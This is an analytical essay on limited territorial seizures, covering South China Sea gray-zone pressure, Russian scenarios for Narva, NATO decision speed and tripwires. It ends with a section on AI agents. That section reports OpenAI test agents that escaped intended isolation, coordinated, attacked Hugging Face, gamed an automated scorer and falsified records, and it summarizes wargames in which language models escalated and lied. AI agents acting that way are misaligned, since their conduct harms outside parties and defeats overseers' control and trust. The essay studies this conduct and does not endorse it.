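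Water cannon can break windows and injure people, but a commander can usually use them without killing anyone. Allies also argue about whether using them counts as an attack, whereas gunfire would leave little doubt.

The maritime militia makes it harder to tell who is acting. It consists of fishing boats whose crews work with the Chinese state, and some crews are paid to occupy disputed waters instead of fishing. In the first week of 2026, the Philippine navy counted 41 Chinese vessels at four disputed places: 19 coast guard ships, 17 militia boats and 5 warships (BusinessWorld, *Philippines*, 2026). The coast guard ships carry identifying numbers, so the main doubt about them is whether their actions count as an attack.

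China can also adjust this kind of pressure to suit its diplomacy. The Philippine military counted 19 Chinese vessels in the week of a regional summit in November 2026 and 48 the week after, according to Daily Tribune's *Chinese vessels in WPS surge to 48 after ASEAN Summit* (2026). The military's spokesman guessed that China had wanted to show fewer ships during the summit, but acknowledged that he had only two weeks of data.

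Low-level force is still dangerous. In the August 2025 collision, the Philippine vessel could easily have been hit instead, and several deaths on board would have come close to the line Marcos had drawn, even if no Chinese officer had intended them. Warships have also moved closer to these confrontations. *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* (Zheng, 2026) describes a confrontation between the two navies in June. A Chinese warship also threatened "compulsory measures" before the Chinese ships turned back the supply mission in September, according to Tarriela in The Maritime Executive's *New Standoff Between China and Philippines Near Second Thomas Shoal*.

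### Is the treaty working?

China's limited use of force may be evidence that the treaty works. China opened fire to take islands from South Vietnam in 1974 and from Vietnam in 1988, according to The National Interest, and the United States did not intervene in either case. China has not done the same to the Philippines. But it has not seized an island from Vietnam by gunfire since 1988 either, and Vietnam has no American guarantee. China may have become more cautious for other reasons, such as trade, or because its coast guard ships now get it much of what it wants.

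On the other reading, the treaty fails because the gains add up. China has controlled Scarborough since 2012, runs military bases on former reefs and can interrupt supplies to the *Sierra Madre*. No single step was worth a war to the United States, so this looks like salami tactics against a target with a powerful ally. The treaty may also never help reverse some of these gains, since the United States would have to start a war to do so.

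The Philippines had no troops at Scarborough Shoal, and China took control without confronting any. At Second Thomas Shoal, the Philippines has kept a few troops on a wrecked ship for 27 years. China could easily overpower them, and the most likely reason it hasn't is the Philippines' defense treaty with the United States. Removing the troops by force would come close to the attack the treaty describes.

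However, a ship covered by the treaty still cannot stay in place without supplies. In April 2024 the Philippines stationed one of its largest coast guard ships at Sabina Shoal, also in the Spratlys. China blocked deliveries, and in September the ship went home with a damaged hull and a crew short of food and water. By January 2026 the Philippine navy was counting 13 Chinese vessels there.

The treaty therefore seems to limit China's methods more than what it can take. That still protects the Philippines, because gains without gunfire are slow and China has not yet managed to remove the *Sierra Madre*. But it also means clearer promises about armed attack, like the 2023 guidelines, probably do little to stop the gradual losses.

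### Making gray-zone aggression a crime

*Legal Deterrence by Denial* (Maass 2025) proposes a legal response to this gap. Under current international law, an act of aggression requires armed force, so unarmed aggression doesn't qualify. Maass argues that this threshold, meant to deter wars of aggression, also deters victims from retaliating, because a victim that uses force first looks like the one starting a war.

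Maass would begin by defining "gray zone aggression" as a state's use of unarmed means against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence. Leaders who ordered serious cases could be guilty of a crime. States would then criminalize specific methods, such as sabotage and cyberattacks, so that those who use them risk arrest. Finally, governments would share intelligence and coordinate their police and courts. Maass calls this deterrence by denial because it aims to make such operations harder to carry out and less likely to succeed, without threatening to punish them afterward.

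Maass rejects the simpler idea of letting victims answer gray-zone acts with military force. Challengers choose these methods because defenders don't want a war, and legal permission to fight would not change that. It would also give aggressive states a new excuse to attack. Maass also rejects a system of agreed sanctions. Like a threat of force, it would deter challengers only if they believed the sanctions would be imposed, and governments are tempted to break such commitments because sanctions hurt the countries that impose them too.

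He concedes several obstacles. The United States has often used gray-zone methods itself and protects its citizens from international courts. China, Russia and Iran may not want to give up a method that works for them, although their leaders also fear foreign interference at home. Many poorer countries distrust legal innovations that powerful states could use to justify interventions. Laws against propaganda could also restrict ordinary political speech.

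Maass's definition is also hard to apply in the South China Sea. It depends on whose sovereignty an act violates, and China and the Philippines both claim sovereignty over Scarborough Shoal. An EEZ gives a state rights over resources but is not part of its territory, so blocking a fishing boat there might not meet the definition. China could also use the definition against the Philippines by arguing that grounding the *Sierra Madre* was gray-zone aggression.

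Enforcement would be just as hard. Coast guard ships carry numbers, so they can usually be identified, but government ships on official duty are immune from arrest by other states. A Philippine attempt to seize a Chinese crew could also cause the clash that both governments have avoided. By ignoring the 2016 ruling, China has shown that it can accept being legally in the wrong if it keeps control of the water.

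The proposal might do more against companies and boat owners, who need foreign customers, banks and insurers. The United States imposed its export restrictions in 2020, years after most of the dredging had finished. Penalties ready to take effect in 2013 would at least have made the islands more expensive to build.

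## A possible seizure in the Baltic, and how defenders try to prevent it

NATO's founding treaty, like the American defense treaty with the Philippines, leaves room for argument over what counts as an armed attack, and all 32 members would have to agree on whether one had occurred. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined the alliance in 2004, all border Russia. For more than a decade, Western analysts have asked whether Russia could take some of their land before NATO agreed on a response.

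### The Narva scenario

Narva is an Estonian city of about 50,000 people, across a river from Russia. Most residents speak Russian. About half are Estonian citizens, a third are Russian citizens and roughly 7,000 have no citizenship, according to Novosti's *Amerikanci objavili scenario ruskog napada na NATO*, a Serbian report from September 2026.

*Russian Threats to NATO's Eastern Flank*, a February 2026 Belfer Center paper by Eric Rosenbach and five coauthors, describes how Russia might seize the city. The scenario is meant as an aid to planning rather than a precise forecast. Russian agents would first study the city and move equipment close to it, while Russian media complained more loudly about the treatment of Russian speakers. A staged attack on residents would supply a pretext. Unmarked fighters and local helpers, posing as insurgents much as Russian soldiers did in Crimea, would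 then cut power and communications and seize the police stations, government offices and armories. Drones hidden in the Baltic states beforehand would help them outgun the first Estonian units to arrive.

All this might take only hours. Over the next 24 to 48 hours, the fighters would set up roadblocks and ambush positions and bring in reinforcements at night. A puppet leader would appeal to Putin for protection, and "aid" convoys would carry in more men and supplies. Russia would deny any part in the takeover and call for a ceasefire. It would also put missiles and air defenses on alert across the border to make helping Estonia look dangerous.

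The Belfer Center team thinks Russia will probably attempt a limited incursion within three years. In their view, Putin's main aim is to split NATO, and he may see an opportunity while the Trump administration's commitment to the alliance is in doubt. They expect him to take more risk than he does with sabotage but less than he took by invading Ukraine in 2022. They give no numerical probability, and much of their argument rests on their reading of Putin's intentions. They also cite the military analyst Michael Kofman's estimate that Russia could be ready for a smaller incursion two to three years after the war in Ukraine ends, and for a full-scale attack after seven to ten. The war is still going on in late 2026, so by his estimate Russia would not be ready for even a small incursion until the very end of the three-year period or later.

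A newer version of the scenario involves hardly any Russian troops. Frederick Kagan, Mason Clark and George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organization, published *What a Limited Russian Incursion Into Estonia Might Look Like* on September 21, 2026. As summarized in ERR's *US think tank paints hypothetical scenario of a limited Russian invasion*, Russian agents already in Narva would seize the museum and the city government building and declare a "Narva People's Republic". If Estonian forces tried to retake the buildings, Russia would attack them with drones based in Russia. Russia could attempt this while most of its army was still in Ukraine.

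ISW also calls its scenario hypothetical. It sees no large Russian buildup near the Baltic states, according to London Business News' *ISW warns Russia could try and seize Estonian city*. ISW wrote the scenario partly because of the discussion that followed the CIA director's August visit to Moscow, according to Daily Baltic's *US think tank outlines possible Russian attack scenario in Narva* (2026). On September 16 Russia's security service restricted movement on its side of the river for ten days, which added to the alarm. But naTemat's *Estonia zbroi Narwę. Właśnie tu Putin może sprawdzić 5. artykuł NATO*, a Polish report, links the restrictions to Russia's parliamentary elections and a possible mobilization. An Estonian foreign ministry official warned against treating possible scenarios as facts, and said Estonia would say so clearly if the danger of an attack had grown.

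### How long NATO would need to decide

Estonia could fight back immediately without asking anyone. To get help from the whole alliance, it would probably begin with Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which lets any member call for consultations when it feels threatened. Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. The members apply it by consensus, so a single government can hold up the decision. Each member then chooses what help to give, which need not include troops. Some governments also need approval at home, as in Germany, where parliament normally has to authorize combat deployments, although the government can act first in an emergency.

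NATO has no fixed timetable for these steps, but past cases give some idea of how long they take.

| Step | Past case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the attacker | Ukraine's acting president names Russian forces in Crimea, 2014 | Less than 2 days |
| Consulting under Article 4 | Russian drones enter Poland, September 2025 | Same day |
| Consulting under Article 4 | Russian fighters enter Estonian airspace, September 2025 | 4 days |
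| Agreeing that Article 5 applies | Terrorist attacks on the United States, September 2001 | 1 day, provided the attack came from abroad |
| Confirming that it came from abroad | The same attacks | Another 20 days |

The 2001 case is the only time NATO has invoked Article 5, and it was politically easy because nobody doubted that the United States had been attacked. In Narva, Russia would try to make allies argue about whether an attack had happened. The Belfer Center team thinks allies could take days to agree even in the case of a much larger, openly Russian offensive. Agreement on a disguised seizure might well take longer, and by then the fighters would have finished their roadblocks, making the city harder to retake.

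### RAND's Baltic war games

After RAND ran a series of war games between the summer of 2014 and early 2015, worry spread that Russia could seize territory before NATO could respond. The games, described in Shlapak and Johnson's *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2016), simulated a Russian invasion meant to occupy Estonia, Latvia or both, a far bigger attack than the one imagined for Narva.

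The players were RAND analysts, American officers and defense officials, and staff from a NATO naval command. They moved battalions and air squadrons across a map divided into hexagons 10 kilometers wide, and used rules and tables to work out the results of combat. NATO had about a week of warning, enough to send aircraft and fly in light infantry but not to bring tanks. Russia usually sent its main force toward Riga, the Latvian capital. A smaller force took the region around Narva in northeastern Estonia and went on toward Tallinn.

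Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga, Tallinn or both within 36 to 60 hours in every game. They had 22 maneuver battalions against NATO's 12, but the difference in equipment mattered more. All the Russian battalions had armored or motorized vehicles, whereas NATO had no tanks in the field and only one battalion with even light armor. Russian players could therefore drive around NATO's infantry, which often could not even retreat. NATO aircraft destroyed many vehicles but, with nothing on the ground to slow the advance, did not have enough time to stop it.

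Shlapak and Johnson saw only bad options for NATO after such a defeat. It could build up an army and fight its way back in, threaten to use nuclear weapons, or accept the loss for the time being. They estimated that about seven brigades, three of them heavily armored, could prevent the quick defeat if they were ready when the fighting began. These brigades could not hold the Baltic states indefinitely, but Russia would face a long war against a much richer alliance.

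The 60-hour figure describes a situation that no longer exists. NATO put a multinational battalion in each Baltic state in 2017. By February 2026 it had about 10,000 troops in the region, alongside about 40,000 active-duty Baltic soldiers, according to Kyiv Independent's *'Ready to fight'*. Germany is also permanently stationing an armored brigade in Lithuania. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, whereas RAND had only assumed that NATO aircraft could use Swedish bases. RAND had also assumed that Russia would keep no more troops facing Ukraine than in the summer of 2014, but most of Russia's army is now there.

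But NATO is less sure of American help. DW's *NATO's eastern members brace for US disengagement* (2026) reports that the Baltic states watched closely that April as President Trump again voiced doubts about the alliance, after several members had refused to support the American war against Iran.

### Is conquering an ally a fait accompli?

Shlapak and Johnson call the occupation of Estonia and Latvia a fait accompli. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, objects that conquering whole countries is ordinary war. He describes the fait accompli as "winning without fighting because you expect the other side not to show up", and an army that has to destroy NATO battalions on its way to Riga cannot expect NATO to stay away.

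RAND's usage has some merit, because a Russian conquest of Latvia, like Iraq's conquest of Kuwait, would leave distant outsiders to decide whether to start a second, larger fight. But the United States had no troops in Kuwait, while NATO soldiers from many countries would be fighting in Latvia from the first day. Their governments would already be at war when they had to decide whether to continue.

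The label affects what defenders buy and where they put it. If they fear conquest, they need armored brigades, air defenses and a way to move reinforcements quickly. A challenger that wants one border town is betting mainly that nobody will fight over it, so brigades near the capital may not deter it. Kofman therefore thinks planners should pay more attention to small, low-value places in Estonia, Latvia or Norway. He cites Sweden's decision to put a small force on Gotland, an island in the Baltic Sea, as a cheap precaution. The force shows that Sweden values the island and means an attacker would have to fight for it.

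Kofman considered even a small seizure unlikely, because Russia had no territorial dispute with these countries and would gain little from the land. He also dismissed the idea that Russia would invade a NATO member just to discredit the alliance, which is the motive in both Narva scenarios. His argument is weaker than it was in 2020, because Putin claimed in 2022 that Narva was historically Russian and has since taken much larger risks in Ukraine. But a remark about history falls well short of a territorial claim, and Russia is already fighting a costly war.

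### Tripwires

A tripwire gives an outsider more to lose by doing nothing, so a challenger has less reason to expect that nobody will fight. Altman calls tripwires "often the best policy tool" against faits accomplis. He adds that deploying one can provoke the challenger, that allied troops may not be enough, and that American troops may not be worth the risks and costs.

Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, argue that forces too small to change the local military balance deter much less than this suggests. They doubt that the deaths of a few soldiers would force a government to fight. German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941, killing 126 Americans, but the United States did not enter the war. It eventually withdrew from Beirut after its troops were killed there in 1983, and from Mogadishu after losses in 1993. Even if deaths created pressure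 to respond, an attacker might expect its new defensive position to outweigh that pressure.

They also question the most famous success. Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, even as a contingency, so the Western garrison may have had no attack to deter. Their main positive evidence comes from Korea. North Korea did not attack in 1949, when a substantial American force was in the South, but did in 1950, when only a small one was left. By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and the Communists had won the Chinese civil war, so the withdrawal probably doesn't fully explain the attack.

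Survey experiments give tripwires limited support. In a study by Michael Tomz that Reiter and Poast describe, Americans read about a president who threatened to push an invader out of a neighboring country and then did nothing. They disapproved more if 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the idea more directly by asking about attacks on troops stationed abroad. Their *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) found that such attacks increased support for escalation only modestly, and more because respondents wanted revenge than because they were concerned about the country's reputation. Their later article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), concludes that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

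These experiments don't settle the matter, because people may react more strongly to real deaths than to deaths described in a survey. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a 2018 dissertation, also argues that nationalism makes even a small force tie a government's hands. The alliance itself may already account for much of the public support for sending troops. Chicago Council's *Americans support using US troops to defend Poland*, a survey from July 2025, found that about six in ten Americans favored using US troops if Russia invaded Poland or the Baltic states. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes an experiment in six countries, which found that a formal alliance with the victim increases support for sending troops, especially in NATO countries. But both studies asked about invasions, and people might feel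 differently about gunmen occupying a city hall.

Russia's beliefs matter most, and polls of Americans don't measure them. The Carnegie Endowment counted about 600 American service members in Estonia in May 2026, along with rotating units in Latvia and Lithuania. It argued that their numbers hardly matter as long as a conventional Russian attack could kill some of them in its first days. But Russia could seize Narva without hurting any allied soldiers, because the main base of the British-led battalion in Estonia is at Tapa, more than 100 kilometers to the west. Troops meant to serve as a tripwire for Narva would have to be in or near the city, where Russia could most easily call their presence a provocation.

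### Forces that can resist at once

Reiter and Poast recommend forces large enough to change the local balance. Such forces make the challenger less confident that it can finish before help arrives, whatever it thinks of the outsider's resolve. They also keep the challenger from completing the seizure. In the worked model, completing the seizure raised the intervention threshold more than any other change.

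The Belfer Center team wants local units and quick reaction forces that can defeat an incursion on their own, and police and intelligence services that break up Russian networks beforehand. Against a few hundred unmarked fighters, those forces need not include armored brigades. The team cites Ukraine, whose troops hardly fired in Crimea in 2014 but quickly secured key points in 2022. Ukraine still lost a great deal of land that year, but it kept Kyiv, so outsiders had a government to help.

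Historical evidence also suggests that garrisons deter seizures, though less strongly than it seems to. Drawing on Altman's data, *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas, 2022) notes that most seizures since 1990 were of places without a garrison. But governments tend to station troops in places they value, so challengers may have been deterred by the owner's determination to keep those places as much as by the troops.

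Drones make a seizure harder to resist. In ISW's version, Russia attacks Estonian troops with drones from across the river. Estonia could then retake the city hall only under constant attack or by striking launch sites inside Russia, which would let Russia present Estonia as the side that had widened the war. ISW therefore recommends counter-drone and electronic warfare systems that NATO can move quickly along its eastern border. Fighting in a mostly Russian-speaking city could also kill civilians and give Russia the pretext it had tried to stage.

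### Authorizing a response in advance

Governments can also decide faster in a crisis by agreeing beforehand on what they will do. NATO did a little of this in 2015, when its defense ministers allowed the alliance's top commander to alert and prepare troops before a political decision, although sending them still requires the members' consent.

The Belfer Center team suggests that allies agree beforehand on what evidence would justify naming Russia publicly, and on how to release intelligence without exposing its source. They also want foreign and defense ministers, not just their staffs, to practice with the actual military plans. They point out that countries can defend Estonia together without waiting for NATO. Re: Russia's *A Quasi-existential Threat*, a 2026 analysis of European opinion, describes a scenario in which Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands, Britain and Poland do this. Their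 action might bring in Germany and other hesitant governments.

A small coalition takes away one of the challenger's main advantages, because a single reluctant government can no longer stop the others from acting. But it has fewer troops than the full alliance, and if the United States stayed out, Russia might conclude that it had split the alliance. Governments have another reason to be careful about authorizing a response in advance, which is that an order to respond within hours leaves little time to discover that a stray drone or a local riot was not an attack.

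Faster decisions also help only up to a point. In the worked model, an outsider that cut its decision time from 12 days to 4 would reduce the share of the territory the challenger could take from 0.60 to 0.20. Deciding in one day would not reduce that share further, because the outsider would not fight over 0.20 or less however quickly it decided.

To protect that last fifth, the outsider has to convince the challenger that it will fight over less. But if it announces exactly when it will fight, the challenger learns how far it can safely go. Altman warns that a clear declared policy "is no panacea". In CEPA's *War Without End*, a study of Russian sabotage and other covert attacks in Europe, Sam Greene proposes, as a compromise, that NATO countries make clear what will trigger a response but keep Russia guessing about what the response will be. This may worry a challenger thinking of crossing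 the line, but it doesn't prevent gains that stop just short of it.

The Belfer Center team wants allies to say that they will use force if a gray-zone attack endangers lives or seriously damages critical infrastructure. Russian agents who occupied an empty museum in Narva at night could claim to have done neither. NATO could instead threaten force over any armed occupation of a public building. Russia could then safely take almost nothing, but NATO's 32 governments would have to convince it that they would risk war even over an empty museum.

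## AI agents that act faster than institutions can respond

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works toward a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, without a person approving each one. Agents can act within seconds, and one organization can run thousands at once. The governments in the Baltic scenarios might need days to agree on a response. If agents allowed a challenger to finish its move in minutes, the challenger would have less reason to worry about that response, and a fait accompli would be more attractive.

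The challenger might be a government or company that uses agents as tools, or possibly a group of agents pursuing an aim that nobody gave them. Most of what agents can take on their own is digital, such as data, money or control of a computer network. Nobody would normally send an army to recover these, so the closest equivalent to military intervention is to cut off the agents' access or undo what they did. The outsider could be the police, a regulator or the company that runs the agents.

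### What extra speed is worth

In the worked model, a challenger that needed 20 days to take the whole territory could safely take just under 0.25 of it if the outsider needed 5 days to decide. If AI agents cut the 20 days to 2, the challenger could take the whole territory before the outsider decided, but it would still stop at 0.60, because the outsider would fight to reverse any larger gain.

| Time to take everything | Outsider's decision time | Share the challenger can safely take |
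|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 5 days | just under 0.25 |
| 10 days | 5 days | just under 0.50 |
| 2 days | 5 days | 0.60 |
| 2 days | 3 days | 0.60 |
| 2 days | 1 day | just under 0.50 |
| 2 days | 0.3 days | 0.20 |

The share the challenger takes depends on the outsider's decision time divided by the time the challenger needs to take everything. Between 0.20 and 0.60, that ratio is roughly the share the challenger can safely take. If the ratio is lower, the challenger can still take 0.20, and if it is higher, the challenger stops at 0.60. If the outsider needs 5 days to decide, the challenger gains nothing more from being able to take everything in less than about 8 days.

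The same limits apply to an outsider that tries to catch up. Cutting its decision time from 5 days to 3 achieves nothing against a two-day challenger, because the challenger needs only 1.2 days to take 0.60. The outsider has to decide in less than 1.2 days to reduce the safe share at all, and in 0.4 days (just under 10 hours) to reduce it to its minimum of 0.20.

AI tools will probably help alliances notice attacks and identify attackers faster, but do less to speed up agreement among their governments. If an alliance takes one day to notice an attack, one day to identify the attacker and three days to agree on a response, eliminating the first two days still leaves three. The alliance would still be too late to stop a challenger that takes its gains in two days.

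Challengers have bottlenecks too, since an army using AI agents still has to drive to the town it wants to seize. If 16 of the original 20 days go into moving troops and digging in, and 4 go into planning and coordination, then instant planning still leaves 16 days. The safe share rises from 0.25 to about 0.31. Agents would help much more with gains that a challenger can take entirely by computer.

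### How long people took to respond in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

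| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| July 11 | The agents' attack on Hugging Face gets under way | 0 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| July 19 | OpenAI identifies an attack on its own internal systems | 8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI realizes that its agents also attacked Hugging Face | 9 |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly | 10 |

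Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on July 16 without realizing that its own agents had carried it out. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to shut off some access that the agents had obtained. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI then realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

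Nine days is fairly quick compared with the 18 days Western governments took to agree on their first penalties over Crimea. But the agents had done most of their work in the first two days, so people were still looking for the attacker a week after the attack ended. According to METR, most of the agents then using the message system were taking part by the afternoon of July 11.

However, Hugging Face did not have to identify the attacker to stop it, whereas a government needs to know whom it would be fighting. Containing a digital attack can therefore take much less time than holding somebody responsible for it.

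The attack was not a fait accompli in the strategic sense. The agents were faster than the people responsible for them, but nothing in METR's findings suggests that they chose to act quickly to keep humans from intervening. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, but in the reasoning METR saw, this was always meant to deceive the scorer and not people.

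That evidence is limited because the investigators had about 1,300 very long records to examine and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could have missed a few attacking agents with different motives. The agents that joined the attack also did so despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned task, so they might behave similarly if they did have a reason to avoid human intervention.

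An incident in Australia went unreported for much longer. An OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, on June 18, 2026, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on September 10. Someone may have detected the access much earlier, but the government couldn't begin to respond until it knew. This delay, too, is evidence of a slow response and not of a strategy by the agent.

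### Beanstalk and the flash crash

Older automated systems had already acted faster than the people overseeing them could respond. Beanstalk was a cryptocurrency project whose depositors could vote to change its rules, and larger deposits carried more votes. On April 17, 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency and used it to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes. The attacker approved a proposal transferring the project's assets to themselves, then repaid the loan. This all happened in a single transaction, which the network processed in seconds. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, of which the attacker kept nearly $80 million.

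The vote and the transfer left the holders no time to react, but the rules had required the proposal to wait about a day before an emergency vote. The proposal was public during that day, next to another one for a donation to Ukraine, but the holders did not recognize the danger until the money had gone. When Beanstalk reopened in August 2022, a group of keyholders had to approve changes before they took effect.

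The attacker also had no reason to limit its aims. The holders could not reverse the transfer once it had gone through, so leaving half the money behind would not have made the attacker any safer from them.

No single challenger was trying to take anything in the flash crash of May 6, 2010. American share prices were already falling when an investment firm began an automated sale of about $4.1 billion in stock futures, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a set price. Other traders' programs reacted to the falling prices, and the Dow Jones share index was soon almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close. It recovered most of that loss within about 20 minutes. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation, and economists still argue about how much the sale contributed.

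An automatic system at the futures exchange did act in time. It detected that a further fall was likely and paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. In June 2010 regulators approved similar pauses for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes. Regulators later replaced this rule with limits on how far a price could move before trading paused.

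Trading halts slow everyone down, so people don't have to decide faster. They also work without anyone knowing who caused the fall or whether it was deliberate. In the worked model, a halt is equivalent to making a seizure take longer. Against an outsider that needs 5 days, a rule that stretched a two-day seizure to 25 days would bring the safe share back down to 0.20. But a delay only helps if someone uses it, as Beanstalk's holders found.

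### Crises played by language models

Simulated crises come closer than the real incidents to showing what agents would do if someone asked them to plan a seizure, though most simulations leave out the outsider. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 two-player games, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do and could lie about it.

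The models mostly did not limit their aims, and they pressed on more often than they consolidated their gains. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. Nuclear moves deterred poorly, since the opponent de-escalated after only about a quarter of them. There were exceptions, such as a game in which Claude was ahead and chose to consolidate its gains by conventional means, partly to avoid the risk that nuclear signals would cause a miscalculation.

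But the rules gave players little reason to stop. The player that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. No third country could enter. The instructions for one scenario described three allies watching the crisis, but nobody played them, and they would lose confidence in a leader who backed down. In the worked model, by contrast, the outsider punishes a challenger for taking too much. Payne lists crises with more than two parties as a subject for further work.

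GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline, because it escalated much further when time was running out. A challenger trying to finish before outsiders decide whether to intervene also faces a deadline, so a model that seems cautious in a slow crisis may be less cautious when it has to act quickly. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. Newer models have since replaced all three that he tested.

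In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a simple game. In each round, every player either attacked or did nothing, and any attack started a war and ended the game. The models played 320 games, 80 under each of four sets of rules. War broke out in 65 percent of the basic two-player games and 81.3 percent of the three-player games. When two players knew in advance which round would be the last, every game ended in war. When two players could send each other messages, 42.5 percent of games did.

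War may have been more common with three players partly because there was one more player who could attack. If each player attacked independently and at the same rate as in the two-player games, adding a third would raise the war rate from 65 to about 79 percent. This estimate is rough because some models attacked far more often than others. Chupilkin also found that the models' written reasoning shifted toward striking first when there were three players.

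But the third player in that game was not really an outsider. It started in the same position as the other two, and the first attack ended the game before the third player could help anyone. Players also had no way to make a small attack, so we can't tell from the results whether having another country present makes a model settle for a smaller gain.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) included outsiders in a simulated crisis over American pressure to acquire Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark. Eight AI models played the game, which had six roles: the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, such as military posturing or an appeal to international institutions. The 3,604 games produced 108,120 choices.

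All eight models escalated more when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, instructions that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future brought escalation back almost to its usual level. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 percent of the games counted, and three of the eight models accounted for all of these cases. The most successful was DeepSeek V3.2, which dealt only with Denmark.

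These results show that models respond strongly to how a crisis is described, but they don't show that outsiders made the models limit their aims. The actions were types of move rather than amounts of territory. Testing the outsiders' effect would also require comparing the same game with and without NATO and Canada.

Adl and Williams describe the alliance's difficulty well in their theory. Each NATO member weighs the burden of resisting the United States against the benefit of upholding a rule against coercion within the alliance. The burden on each member falls as more of them join. If the total burden is 12, shared equally, and each member values the rule at 3, a fifth member would gain by joining four others, but a country acting alone would lose 9, so each may wait for the rest. In the simulation, however, a single player acts for NATO, which removes much of the difficulty of reaching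 agreement.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation with more countries, in which five models each ran eight fictional nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 options. One version began with an invasion, so uninvolved nations could have responded as outsiders. All the models escalated, with no predictable pattern. The study measured how far the crises escalated, so it does not show whether an invader took less because it feared the other nations.

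An AI model used to plan a limited seizure would also need to predict when outsiders would fight. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models whether Britain or NATO would enter a war after missiles flew toward British bases on Cyprus. The models' reasoning was more consistent about NATO's formal rules than about Britain. On Britain, they differed in how much weight they gave politicians' demands compared with the movements of British warships. This is a serious weakness for a challenger that relies on such advice, because intervention usually depends on what particular governments want.

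None of these studies directly tests the advantage of speed. In the three games from 2026, all players moved at the same time in each round, so no challenger could finish before an outsider had its turn. A better test would let the challenger make several moves for each one the outsider makes, and let the challenger choose how much to take. Researchers could then vary the outsider's delay and see whether the models took more as the delay grew.

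### Undoing the gain or punishing it later

Finishing quickly helps a challenger less when the gain is easy to reverse, as digital gains often are. After the flash crash, exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from those of a few minutes earlier, so traders who had bought shares for almost nothing did not keep them. Suppose the outsider gives up only 2 to undo a completed digital gain and succeeds 90 percent of the time. The threshold then falls to 2/90, or about 0.02, and finishing quickly does the challenger almost no good.

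Copied information is different because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. If the chance of success is only 10 percent, an attempt to recover everything is worth 10 to the outsider, which is less than the cost of 12, so the challenger can keep it all. A government that learns after 84 days that someone has read its files can improve its security, but the reader will still know what was in them.

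Reversing a gain can also require a decision as slow and political as a military one. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. In July most of the network adopted new software that returned the money to the investors. Some users objected that nobody should rewrite past transactions, and they kept the old version running as a separate currency.

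The network did not reverse the Beanstalk theft. The DAO theft, which it did reverse, involved more than 4 percent of all ether in existence, whereas Beanstalk's attacker left with about 0.02 percent. This looks like a threshold below which outsiders, here the wider network, don't intervene, but two other differences could also explain the outcome. Beanstalk's attacker quickly moved the money through a service that hides where it came from, and by 2022 Ethereum's users were much less willing to reverse transactions.

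Outsiders who can't undo a gain may still punish it. Suppose a fast challenger takes 0.60, and the authorities later identify it 80 percent of the time and impose a penalty of 0.50. The expected penalty is 0.40, which leaves the challenger with 0.20, the same amount it could have taken slowly without being punished. If the authorities identify it only 20 percent of the time, the expected penalty is 0.10 and the challenger is left with 0.50. Slow punishment can therefore deter a fast challenger only if the challenger expects to be identified.

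Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A challenger might try to avoid punishment by making a deliberate attack look like such an accident, much as American leaders blamed overzealous agents for the seizures in Florida.

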